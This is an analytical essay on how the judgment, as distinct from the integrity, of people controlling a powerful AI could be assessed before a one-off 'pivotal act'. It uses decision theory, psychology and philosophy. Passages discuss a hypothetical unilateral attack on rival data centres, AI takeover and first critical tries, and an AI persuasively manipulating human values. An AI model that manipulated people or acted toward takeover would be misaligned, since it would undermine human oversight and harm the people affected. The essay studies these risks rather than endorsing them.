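# Assessing the judgment, not just the integrity, of would-be AI controllers

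## Who would control advanced AI, and what depends on them

Several plans for introducing advanced AI safely end with a few people giving orders to a very powerful system. Much of the technical work behind these plans concerns whether the system will do what its operators tell it. Another obvious worry is that the operators might abuse their position. People less often discuss whether honest operators would make good decisions, and whether anyone could find that out before handing them the system.

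Suppose a dozen people at one company have built an AI that does what they tell it and is more capable than anything their rivals have. They believe that two other projects will catch up within weeks and that at least one of them is careless about safety. Their AI could stop both, for example by disabling the data centres where the rivals train their models. Even if nobody on the team wants power for its own sake, they have to work out whether the rivals are as close and as careless as they look, whether the AI would do only what the team intends, how governments would react to an attack on hardware on their soil, and what to do afterwards. They can't rehearse any of this and may not get a second try, but waiting could be worse than acting.

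The dozen people are controllers. A controller is a person or small group whose instructions a very powerful AI system follows. They are considering a pivotal act, a limited action, taken with a powerful AI, that decisively changes whether the arrival of advanced AI goes well. They may also have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to prevail over all rivals. A team's lead could be enough for one limited act and no more. But if that act is to shut down everyone else, the team may well hold a decisive strategic advantage afterwards, whether or not it wanted one.

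The term "pivotal act" comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* marks it as a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch but should not. "Pivotal" once covered catastrophes as well as rescues, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for good events that settle a win or drastically raise the chance of one. The page's opening sentence, quoted in the post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, sets the bar at "a large positive difference a billion years later". The same post suggests that most people picked the term up from context and never read the page. Examples include preventing all hostile superintelligences with tolerable collateral damage, and uploading fifty safety researchers to run at a thousand times normal speed. Someone choosing between these acts would get no feedback on whether they had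 chosen well on the timescale that matters.

### Five success stories

How much a plan depends on its controllers varies a good deal from plan to plan. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, set out the differences in a table. He had noticed that researchers who all said they wanted "safe" AI did not mean the same thing by it, so he asked what "success story" each had in mind, that is, by what route their work was supposed to lead to a good outcome. He described five:

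- Sovereign Singleton: an autonomous, superhumanly intelligent AI takes over the world and optimises it according to some specification of human values.
- Pivotal Tool: people use an AI that answers questions or carries out tasks to perform one pivotal but limited act, after which it stops and waits for instructions.
- Corrigible Contender: a semi-autonomous AI acts on the short-term preferences of its user or users, and holds its own against other people's AIs in the competition for resources and influence. ("Corrigible" means open to correction.)
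- Interim Quality-of-Life Improver: world powers agree to limit AI capabilities so that safety researchers have more time, and in the meantime fairly safe, limited AIs cure diseases and solve technical problems.
- Research Assistant: a project with a lead uses AI helpers to widen it, on the way to one of the more definitive stories.

He then rated each story on seven dimensions, six of which appear here.

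| Success story | Reliance on human safety | AI's autonomy | Difficulty of the AI safety work | Lead over rivals needed | Strong global coordination assumed | Access limited to a few |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereign Singleton | Low | High | Very high | High | No | Yes |
| Pivotal Tool | High | Low | Medium | High | No | Yes |
| Corrigible Contender | High | Medium | High | None | No | No |
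| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Medium | Low | Low | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research Assistant | Medium | Low | Low | Low | No | Yes |

Dai used "reliance on human safety" to mean how much a story depends on humans being safe, or on somebody solving human safety problems. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* describes such a problem as the human counterpart of a known problem in AI. A cleaning robot trained in a factory may behave dangerously in an office because the office is unlike anything it was trained on. A person can likewise face a situation that nothing in their experience has prepared them for. The dozen people above may have long and distinguished careers that haven't prepared them to control advanced AI.

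Dai called these ratings subjective, and they are rough, but the pattern makes sense. Someone has to tell a Pivotal Tool which act to perform, and the outcome can be no better than that choice. A Sovereign Singleton takes no further orders once running, so its makers' later mistakes matter less. They do have to get the specification right beforehand, which is presumably part of why Dai rated the safety work for this story "very high" in difficulty. The Pivotal Tool is easier to build but depends more on the people who use it, so a developer who settles for it because the Sovereign is too hard has moved part of the problem from engineering to the choice of operators.

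The "high" rating for the Corrigible Contender is the more surprising one, because no single team is in charge of the world in that scenario. It assumes neither a lead over rivals nor restricted access. But each system does what its own users want, and nothing in the design corrects a user who wants something foolish. One reader suggested "medium" instead, because a well-designed Contender would act on what its users would prefer after reflection rather than on the preferences they express today. That seems fair if the AI can work out what they would prefer, but otherwise "high" is right.

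### Assuming competent operators

Commenters on Dai's table disagreed about the Pivotal Tool's reliance on human safety. One thought it should be low. Another, citing moral hazard, argued that an AI that waits for orders may tempt its users for as long as they have it, whereas a Sovereign tempts its developers mainly during development, when they may not yet hold any special power.

Temptation is a problem of integrity, but the same commenter also quoted dangers Dai had described elsewhere that would affect honest people too. AI might give people so much power so fast, or put them in such novel situations, that their values no longer apply or give more or less random answers. An AI sincerely trying to help might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. The commenter concluded that humans who control long-term outcomes must have good judgment, and that this becomes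 more of a problem the more the AI is built for carrying out tasks.

The first commenter then explained that he had assumed highly competent, safety-conscious people would build the tool, and that their pivotal act would itself prevent the troubles Dai described. The other commenter, who had raised moral hazard, replied that even this assumption would not reduce the reliance, only the likelihood that a lack of human safety becomes a problem.

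The reply is right, and most engineers would probably agree. A bridge that hangs from one cable depends on that cable however good the steel is. Good steel makes a collapse less likely, so the owners have a strong reason to test it. The assumption of competent operators is still useful, though. If a plan can't be made to rely less on its operators, the main way left to improve it is to choose better ones. In that case, assuming that they are highly competent is no longer a harmless simplification, and somebody has to check whether it's true.

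The commenter who made that assumption also offered a sample command, "Give me the ability to shut-down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future". The AI was to do this with as little disruption to the existing world order as possible, and to interpret the whole command as the speaker intended. The command is sensible, but an obedient AI would leave the speaker to decide which projects are unsafe, how much disruption is too much, and when the ban should end. Telling the AI to follow the speaker's intention helps only if that intention is definite and good.

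In the same discussion, a reader argued that shutting down rival projects would at least leave a much safer world for finishing the work on alignment. Dai doubted that it would be much safer, because the team would own an extremely powerful AI that takes human commands, many people and governments would want it, and the team's unilateral action would have destabilised world politics. He asked what the team would do next. The controllers' first decision would probably commit them to many more, each about as unfamiliar as the first.

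### Plans that avoid a single controller

One response is to stop planning around single decisive acts. A reply to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* proposes dropping the term "pivotal act" because it nudges people towards heroic actions, which mostly aren't how people make complex systems safer. In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch separates the good outcome from the single act. Many institutions could bring about the outcome together, through what he calls a pivotal process, without any one of them carrying out a pivotal act. He expects this to create less dangerous dynamics between AI labs and militaries than one lab planning to do everything alone. He grants that it means solving a great many coordination problems, and he doesn't claim that humanity will solve them.

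The benefit of Critch's route is that no one team would have to make the decision in the opening case. Judgment would still matter, because the people who run the institutions would still have to decide things, and Dai's rating of the Corrigible Contender suggests that dependence on humans can stay high even when control is spread out. The route may also be unavailable. Dai has since written in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that the nature of advanced AI, or the economics that follow it, may favour concentration of power so strongly that no good solution exists. He thinks at least one of a group of such risks probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. A pause that long would need people with the authority to impose it and the judgment to know when to lift it.

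### Who the controllers might be

In late 2026 the plausible controllers are mostly people who already hold office. The chief executives of the leading AI companies decide what their companies train and release, and their boards have the formal power to overrule or dismiss them. Presidents, ministers and security officials might take charge of a system once they saw it as decisive. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The signatories are a reasonable first list for the United States, but the list omits China and the engineers with the access to give a system orders directly.

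Formal authority may not show who would actually control an advanced AI. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. An assessment of the company's leadership would have needed to cover both his judgment and the board's. In a crisis lasting a few weeks, it might not be clear until late whose instructions the AI would follow.

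None of these people got their positions by showing that they would decide well about a pivotal act. Directors choose chief executives to run companies, and voters choose presidents for all sorts of reasons. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, a 2024 list of neglected problems, says that current processes do not seem to put humanity's wisest and most moral at the top, and cites factory farming as a sign of how poorly humanity has avoided large-scale, needless harm. Factory farming is fair evidence about humanity as a whole but weak evidence about any particular leader. Still, the skills that win such positions are unlikely to be the same as those needed to decide well about a pivotal act.

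### Predictive validity

Choosing people with good judgment more reliably than luck would require a test, meaning anything observable beforehand that separates people who would decide well from people who would not. It could be an exam, a forecasting record or an interview. The standard for judging a test is predictive validity, which is how well its scores predict later performance at the task that matters. Psychologists usually express it as a correlation, *r*. An *r* of 0 means the score does not help predict later performance, and an *r* of 1 means it predicts that performance perfectly.

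Suppose that, unknown to anyone, 100 of 200 candidates would make the decision well and the other 100 badly. A test passes the 100 with the highest scores. With this even split, the number who pass but would decide badly is 50 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between passing and deciding well.

| Predictive validity (*r*) | Bad deciders among the 100 who pass |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 35 |
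| 0.6 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 |

An assessment with a validity of 0.3 would prevent three in ten of the bad choices that choosing at random would produce. For a decision that affects everyone alive, that would be worth a lot of money and effort. Someone who passed would still have more than a one-in-three chance of getting the decision wrong, so a pass at this level is a reason to prefer one candidate to another, but it doesn't show that the candidate can be trusted with the decision.

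The harder part of the definition is "the task that matters". Suppose, using invented figures, that scores on a test correlate at 0.7 with skill at forecasting world events, and that forecasting skill correlates at 0.3 with deciding well about a pivotal act. If forecasting skill is the only thing connecting the test to the decision, the test's validity for the decision is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and about 40 of the 100 who pass would decide badly. If other things connect them as well, the validity could be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.89. A negative validity would mean that people with higher scores tend to decide worse.

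Testers can measure a figure like the 0.7 because forecasters make many forecasts and events show who was right. No comparable group exists for measuring the 0.3, which would require people who had each made a decision about a pivotal act, with results that outsiders could score. Testers would also have to agree on what counts as a good decision. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* calls for more wisdom, in the sense of high-quality moral reflection and philosophical caution more than forecasting ability. A candidate could be excellent at forecasting and poor at this kind of reflection, or the reverse.

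## How judgment differs from integrity

Anyone who wants to test for judgment has to know how it differs from the honesty people usually have in mind when they call someone trustworthy. Research on trust at work is a good place to start. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Most of the world would be vulnerable in this way to the controllers of a very powerful AI, probably without having been asked whether they were willing.

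From more than twenty earlier accounts, Mayer and colleagues distilled three qualities that make a person seem trustworthy:

- Ability: the skills and characteristics that let someone have influence in a particular domain.
- Benevolence: wanting to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any selfish profit motive.
- Integrity: holding to principles that the person who trusts them finds acceptable.

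Integrity in the everyday sense includes not using a position for one's own ends, so it covers part of what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. Judgment falls under ability, because they treat judgment and business sense, two of the nine bases of trust Gabarro had listed earlier, as similar to ability.

They argue that the three qualities are separable, though they don't claim the qualities are unrelated. Their example is a mentor who wishes a junior colleague well but could seriously damage the colleague's career by not knowing who in the firm should hear what. A controller who means well but warns the wrong government first could do the same kind of damage on a larger scale. Ability is also specific to a domain. An employer may trust an engineer with analysis but not with a call to an important customer, and a chief executive who has raised billions has mainly shown that they can raise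 money.

This theory describes how trustworthy a person appears, which may differ from how trustworthy they are. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because third parties can vouch for it before two people have dealt with each other much. Most people would never get past that stage with a controller.

### The parts of judgment

Judgment is the ability to reach sound decisions when rules and precedent do not settle them. It is narrower than ability, but it still has several parts. The dozen people deciding whether to disable their rivals' data centres would need all of these:

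- Reading the situation. Are the rivals really weeks away, and does the evidence that one of them is careless amount to more than gossip?
- Finding options. Is there anything between an attack and doing nothing, such as taking the evidence to a government?
- Estimating likelihoods. How probable is it that the attack works, or that a government treats it as an act of war?
- Weighing ends. How much risk of war is worth accepting to stop a careless project?
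- Choosing the moment. Will next week bring better information, or only a stronger rival?
- Knowing when to defer or stop. Does somebody else know more, and what would persuade the team to call the attack off halfway?

A person can be good at some of these and bad at others. Someone who estimates likelihoods well when other people pose the questions may never think of the option that would have made the attack unnecessary.

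### A feel for particulars

Philosophers have long doubted that anyone could turn these skills into a set of rules. In the classic account, the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle called this quality *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom, and argued that it requires knowledge of particular cases. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will do a patient less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Knowledge of particulars comes from experience, so Aristotle thought that young people could excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom. If he was right, nobody has had the experience that would make them wise about pivotal acts, and even the best candidates will have gained their experience in other areas.

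Aristotle also distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the power to achieve whatever aim one has. Practical wisdom needs good aims, and he concluded that only a good person could have it. A test of judgment would then be partly a test of character. That would not make the test any easier, because, as *Isaiah Berlin and the aesthetics of judgment* points out, good character seems as elusive as good judgment, and explaining each by the other is circular. Elsewhere Aristotle treated character and judgment as distinct. Mayer and colleagues note that in his *Rhetoric* listeners believe a speaker because of his intelligence, character and goodwill, which match their own three factors. "Intelligence" in that passage translates *phronesis*, the same Greek word that is translated as "practical wisdom".

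Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, thought that good judgment did not require good character. Berlin (1996), the *New York Review of Books* printing of his 1957 BBC radio talk *Political Judgement*, describes judgment as a special understanding of public life that successful statesmen have "whether they are wicked or virtuous".

Berlin's argument starts from the premise that there are few laws of politics. Hörcher (2026), in *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history*, connects this with Berlin's belief that people are free and that nations differ in political culture much as individuals differ in their values. A statesman in a crisis could ask specialists to collect similar cases from history and work out what they have in common. But the cases would be few, and removing whatever was unique to each would leave too little to help and might discard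 the detail that mattered most.

According to Berlin, good statesmen instead take in a mass of shifting, overlapping facts about particular people and places, and see how they fit together and what is likely to follow. He compared this to the way a conductor knows an orchestra. A driver in desperate haste who comes to a rickety bridge can't stop to survey it, so a knowledge of engineering helps only if it has become almost an instinct. Berlin wanted science to explain whatever it could, but he thought theories could not even partly replace this gift, and he doubted that anyone could teach it.

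Berlin's examples separate judgment from intelligence and from good intentions. He thought Joseph II, who ruled Austria in the 1780s, was very probably cleverer and better read than Bismarck. He also thought Joseph was a morally better man than Frederick the Great or Catherine the Great, and far more benevolent, yet they were much better at getting what they wanted. Joseph had to withdraw most of his reforms in Hungary a few weeks before he died.

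Technical expertise is distinct from both judgment and integrity. Berlin thought that scientific training often makes people worse at politics, because they expect methods that work in their own field to work everywhere. He offered little evidence for this sweeping claim, but experts do face decisions that their expertise can't settle. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes how some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. Their knowledge of physics let them interpret the calculations, but somebody still had to decide how much checking was enough. The same piece warns that in a secret AI project a tiny group of executives and officials would decide which safety concerns to take seriously.

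Luck is harder to separate from judgment. Berlin remarked at the end of his essay that people of good judgment seem to be lucky more often than others. They may prepare for more possibilities, or historians may call lucky people wise. Berlin chose his examples knowing how each had ended, and a good outcome does not prove that a decision was good, so we can't tell from his examples which explanation is right.

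### Coherent beliefs and values

Decision analysts, whose field grew out of statistics and operations research after the Second World War, are more optimistic about method. They think people decide well when they combine their beliefs and values coherently, and that they can do this on paper. The decision-maker lists the options, lists the ways the world might turn out to be, gives each of these states a probability, and puts a value on every combination of option and state. The expected value of an option *a* is then

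EV(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × V(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over all the states *s*. Coherence means, among other things, that the probabilities add up to 1 and that the preferences don't run in a circle. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.

Suppose the dozen people put these invented values on their choices, where 100 is the best result and 0 the worst.

| | Rivals close and careless | Rivals slower or more careful |
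| --- | --- | --- |
| Act now | 80 | 30 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 |

If *p* is the probability that the rivals are close and careless, acting is worth 80*p* + 30(1 − *p*) and waiting is worth 100(1 − *p*). Acting is better whenever *p* is above 7/15, or about 47%. The team can use this threshold to see which disagreements matter. Two members who put *p* at 60% and 90% don't need to resolve their difference, since both should want to act.

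But two members who put it at 30% and 60% would be equally coherent and would want opposite things. Coherence can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. Judging that requires knowing the rivals well, the kind of skill Berlin was describing.

The calculation also covers only the options the team has thought of. At *p* = 50%, acting is worth 55 and waiting 50, so the team should act. If they could first find out for certain how close and careless the rivals were, they would act in one case and wait in the other, for an expected value of 90. Finding out would therefore be worth up to 35 points, compared with the 5 points gained by acting rather than waiting. A team that never thought of finding out could do the calculation correctly and still miss that larger gain.

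The two accounts therefore mostly describe different parts of judgment. Decision analysis helps with weighing ends and keeping probabilities consistent, while Berlin's gift is for reading the situation and seeing what could be done about it. Berlin and a decision analyst would still disagree about how far to trust that gift. Berlin would say that the numbers in the table are worthless without it. The analyst would reply that other people can dispute numbers, but nobody can check a feeling that a leader can't put into words. Outsiders who have to choose a controller should sympathize a good deal with the analyst.

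### Some hard cases

An honest controller can still act too early. If the evidence available to the team supports a *p* of 30%, acting is worth 45 and waiting 70 by the values in the table, but a controller who is frightened of being late may order the attack anyway. Another honest controller may wait too long. If the evidence supports 60%, acting is worth 60 and waiting 40, but this controller keeps asking for one more report. Both make good-faith errors of about the same size, and more integrity would not have helped either.

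A controller who holds back from ordering an attack because the order would end their career has put their own interests first, which is a failure of integrity. Outsiders could not easily tell this from honest hesitation, and a controller who waits may look more responsible because delay resembles caution.

A shrewd liar presents the opposite problem. In July 1870 Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between the Prussian king and the French ambassador so that it read like a snub. He released it to the press, and France declared war within a week, as he had hoped. Isaiah Berlin thought Bismarck far from admirable but perhaps the most effective statesman of his century. Aristotle would have called him clever but not wise. Either way, a dishonest controller with Bismarck's gifts would be more dangerous than a dishonest bungler, so selecting for this kind of judgment helps only if the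 candidates' integrity is already reasonably secure.

The most difficult case is a leader whose self-interest distorts sincere beliefs. The head of an AI company might become convinced that the world is safest if that company builds advanced AI first, which would also justify what the leader already wanted to do. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which a person's wishes influence how they seek and weigh evidence. The leader would pass a test of honesty because they aren't lying.

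The distorted belief is a failure of judgment because the leader has misread the situation. Whether it is also a failure of integrity depends on what the leader does about it. Most experienced people know that wanting something makes it easier to believe. A leader who knows this and asks a sceptical colleague to attack the plan has done what honesty requires, even if the belief survives and turns out to be wrong. One who keeps the sceptic out of the meeting has protected a private interest, without quite admitting it. Mayer and colleagues count agreement between a person's words and actions as part of integrity, so a leader who sincerely reasons their way out of an inconvenient commitment would rate lower on both judgment and integrity.

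Behavior that looks reckless can also have different causes. American criminal codes often define recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A controller who fails to see the risk has made an error of judgment and isn't reckless in this sense. If the controller sees the risk and goes ahead because other people will bear the harm, the main failure is of integrity. Other controllers may see the risk, expect to share the harm, and honestly think the gamble worth taking for everyone. They have weighed the ends differently from most people, and whether that is an error depends on whose standard of judgment counts.

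### What matters most in an AI leader

AI safety writers disagree about which of these qualities to worry about. In *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Greenblatt treats them separately when he discusses Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He guesses that LessWrong readers are too pessimistic about how good the decisions of Anthropic's leaders will be, and that the company's employees are too optimistic. He is more confident that the readers are too pessimistic about the leaders' intentions and virtue.

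A commenter in the thread replied that people overrate the importance of intentions. In the commenter's view, a leader's ultimate values matter mainly if that leader wins the race and has no competitors left. Until then, the leader's willingness to give up a chance to gain power for something else, such as safety, matters most. The commenter reasoned that at every point in a race, especially near the end, a developer can gain a lot of expected power by sacrificing safety. Leaders who care about safety will therefore often fund safety research, which doesn't reduce their power, but they face hard choices when safety and power conflict.

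The commenter applied this to Anthropic, citing among other things its focus on automating AI research, and ended up trusting Google DeepMind slightly more. That conclusion may be right, but the evidence does little to distinguish a desire for power from poor judgment. A leader who wanted power would try to be the first to automate AI research, but so would an honest leader who had wrongly concluded that being first was the safest course.

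Another participant answered that reasonableness and epistemic competence, or skill at forming accurate beliefs, are also key. This participant mentioned how well leaders update on evidence, how much motivated reasoning sways them, how well they think about the future, and how competent they are in general. The first commenter agreed that these were complementary and denied having meant that only attitude to power mattered. The two ended up differing mainly in emphasis.

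The emphasis on power seems right for the race, where the temptation is constant and fairly easy to recognise. It is less helpful for a controller who must decide on a pivotal act. Someone who always declines power would decline to act even when this let a careless rival take control, so a controller has to judge which opportunities to refuse. A controller with good intentions can also make many mistakes. Writers in these debates describe a company whose leaders sincerely pursue its mission but hold biased beliefs about what would serve it, or never think through some of the consequences.

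### Errors about means and errors about ends

In most of the mistakes so far, the controller wanted something reasonable but chose a poor way of getting it. A controller can also pursue a bad goal and achieve it. For example, the dozen people might succeed in banning advanced AI for a century, and their great-grandchildren might conclude that the ban had caused far more deaths than it prevented.

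Dai discussed errors of this kind in two December 2018 posts, both indexed at LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety*. The posts apply his idea of human safety problems to people's values. Dai suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small range of cases with unclear boundaries, and badly outside it, whereas an ordinary software bug shows up only in rare cases.

One of his examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Most people have no reliable instincts about whether it is all right to switch the game off, whether saving it first helps if nobody plans to resume it, or whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Leaving the game running could also be a mistake, because if switching it off is harmless, the computing power could have gone to something more valuable.

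Some readers thought Dai was too pessimistic. One argued that people can reason explicitly, and so can often notice when their quick reactions no longer apply. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning check each other, but replied that both can be wrong in the same direction, or people can be so confident in one that they override the other. Another reader trusted instinct more than reflection, since a grand theory may imply that a whole class of people should be killed, even though this feels wrong. Dai replied that instincts are formed in a narrow range of situations. Both have a point. A controller whose instincts conflicted with their theory would have a good reason to postpone anything irreversible, if the situation allowed it.

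A controller's ends can be wrong by the standard of what the same person would want after learning more and thinking longer, whether or not there is an objective morality. People regret things they wanted, often for reasons they could have appreciated at the time. So the more basic objection that values can't be mistaken, because there is nothing to check them against except the values themselves, seems too strong.

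The line between judgment and integrity is least clear when someone is wrong about what is worth doing. For Mayer and colleagues, integrity requires principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so a sincere fanatic who never lies would still lack it. In the everyday sense, the fanatic may have plenty of integrity and still be terribly wrong about what is worth doing. Decision analysis would not identify this as bad judgment, since it takes the decision-maker's values as given. Neither would Berlin, who credits statesmen with judgment for achieving their ends, good or bad. Only Aristotle's account makes good ends a condition of judging well.

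Other people could also cause such errors deliberately. Dai noted that an AI can measure its progress at changing someone's values by checking whether the person has accepted the new ones. Defending the person is harder, because a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a good general way to do that. Epistemic competence includes a willingness to change one's mind in response to a good argument, but a manipulator could exploit that willingness.

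## The case that judgment in a one-off decision cannot be measured

Isaiah Berlin doubted that anyone could teach political judgment. A sceptic who rejects his view of politics could still doubt that anyone can measure it before a pivotal act, by an argument that is mostly statistical:

1. Skill at making decisions shows only over many decisions that somebody can score.
2. A decision about a pivotal act has no adequate reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to estimate a success rate.
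3. The outcome of such a decision mixes skill with luck.
4. The candidates reached their positions partly through past luck, so their careers don't show how well they decide.
5. Therefore no measure of their judgment about a pivotal act exists.

There is a good deal of truth in all four premises, but some of them are weaker than they look.

### How many decisions it takes

Suppose that good judges choose correctly 70% of the time and poor judges 50%, and that a candidate is equally likely to be either. The candidate then gets one decision right. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that the candidate is a good judge becomes

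(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58.

One success raises the probability that someone is a good judge from 50% to about 58%. Five successes in a row raise it to about 84%, because a good judge has a 16.8% chance of succeeding five times in a row and a poor judge has only a 3.1% chance.

The 84% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because outsiders mainly want to know whether the candidate will get the next decision right. A candidate chosen at random from this pool has a 60% chance of doing so, and one with five straight successes has only about a 67% chance, because even good judges are wrong 30% of the time.

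Testers might want something more reliable, say a test that passes at most 5% of poor judges and at least 80% of good ones. The usual approximation for the number of independent decisions they would need is

*n* ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 37,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The testers would pass anyone who got at least 24 of the 37 right. The number depends heavily on how much better the good judges are.

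| Success rate of good judges (poor judges: 50%) | Independent decisions needed |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | about 153 |
| 70% | about 37 |
| 90% | about 8 |

Few leaders make 37 major decisions that outsiders can judge right or wrong. Their decisions are also rarely independent. If an executive bet five times that larger AI models would work better and was right each time, the five wins are little more evidence of good judgment than one, because they all rested on the same belief.

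Assessors lack the knowledge of pivotal acts that they would need to judge a leader's reasoning from a single decision. They could still ask which options the leader considered and what evidence would have changed the leader's mind, and so learn much more than whether the decision was right. But a chess coach who spots a weak player from the moves in a single game, as coaches often can whoever wins, knows what a good move looks like because people have played a great many games of chess.

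A better objection is that some of the skills involved can be tested without waiting for weighty decisions. Forecasters, for instance, can answer hundreds of questions with clear answers, and there is evidence that the best of them keep performing well. A test does need many scored cases, but this rules it out only if the cases have to be decisions as large as the one that matters.

### Decisions without precedent

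Even a long record is of little use if its cases are too unlike the next decision. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when experience produces real skill. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

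They concluded that people should trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had an adequate chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

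Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, and they call it an environment of roughly zero validity. Some people will still succeed by chance, and they are likely to mistake their luck for skill. Confidence does not help to identify the skilled either. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he had come to know each of them, but results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

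In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus among psychologists, dating from the 1990s, that people can develop expertise in making decisions, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Feedback can also do harm. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate, from wicked ones, where it misleads. Kahneman and Klein repeat one of his examples, an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

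Controllers could face a similar problem. If they disable a rival project because it looks dangerous, nobody will find out whether it would have caused a disaster. A leader who always overestimates such threats could shut down one harmless project after another and become more confident each time no disaster follows.

Still, an uncertain environment can have regularities. Kahneman and Klein count warfare and poker as both highly uncertain and highly valid, because the best moves reliably improve the odds. A confrontation between AI projects and governments may have such regularities too, but the chance to learn them is more clearly missing. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a burning skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters may have decades of experience, but none with that kind of fire.

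The question of how much a pivotal act would differ from past decisions is closely related to what writers on AI call the "first critical try". The phrase is associated with *AGI Ruin*, a list by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky of reasons to expect disaster. He says that every difficulty on the list could be solved with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that the first serious failure may kill everyone.

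The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, ties the idea of a first critical try to the first time an AI could take over the world if it chose to. From then on, safety depends on the AI's choices rather than its abilities. Carlsmith is writing about the AI's motives, but several of his points also apply to its operators' judgment.

Carlsmith points out that people do sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, generally by practising in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. Two months before the first landing, for example, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 16 kilometres of the moon's surface and came back. Carlsmith adds that researchers can learn from failures that don't end the world, such as catching an AI in an attempted takeover. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's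 Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes two other AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Sam Marks, making much the same point. Christiano separates the claim that there will be a first critical try from the claim that nobody can learn anything before it.

Practice of this kind works better for engineering than for politics. The moon's gravity was the same for Apollo 10 as for the landing, but a government may respond to a real attack on its data centres quite differently from how its officials behaved in an exercise. Controllers can practise some things, such as deciding whether to release a worrying model or whether to believe a warning from their own staff. Carlsmith sees the suspicion that practice won't carry over as a core part of the worry about first critical tries, and that suspicion seems well founded for controllers.

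He adds that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening, so a controller may treat the decisive choice as routine. He also thinks the world may be able to avoid some critical tries by making sure that no single AI is ever strong enough to take over. He thinks people should aim for that, and should also try to avoid situations in which humans could take over.

So the claim that there is no adequate reference class is true, but only as a matter of degree. Several classes are partly relevant, but their cases are hard to score. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor to stop a rival from building a dangerous technology. That is about as close a precedent as history offers, yet scholars still dispute whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one.

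### Judging decisions by their outcomes

Suppose the dozen people act on good evidence and the attack starts a war. Most survivors would call the decision terrible. If the attack had happened to succeed, the same decision on the same evidence would look brilliant.

Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

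Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. The true effect may be larger, because each student rated both versions of every case and many said they had repeated their earlier answer. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but as a group the seven had still let outcomes affect their ratings. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

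The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey ruled this out in another experiment, with gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the safe $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, even though the result had no effect on him.

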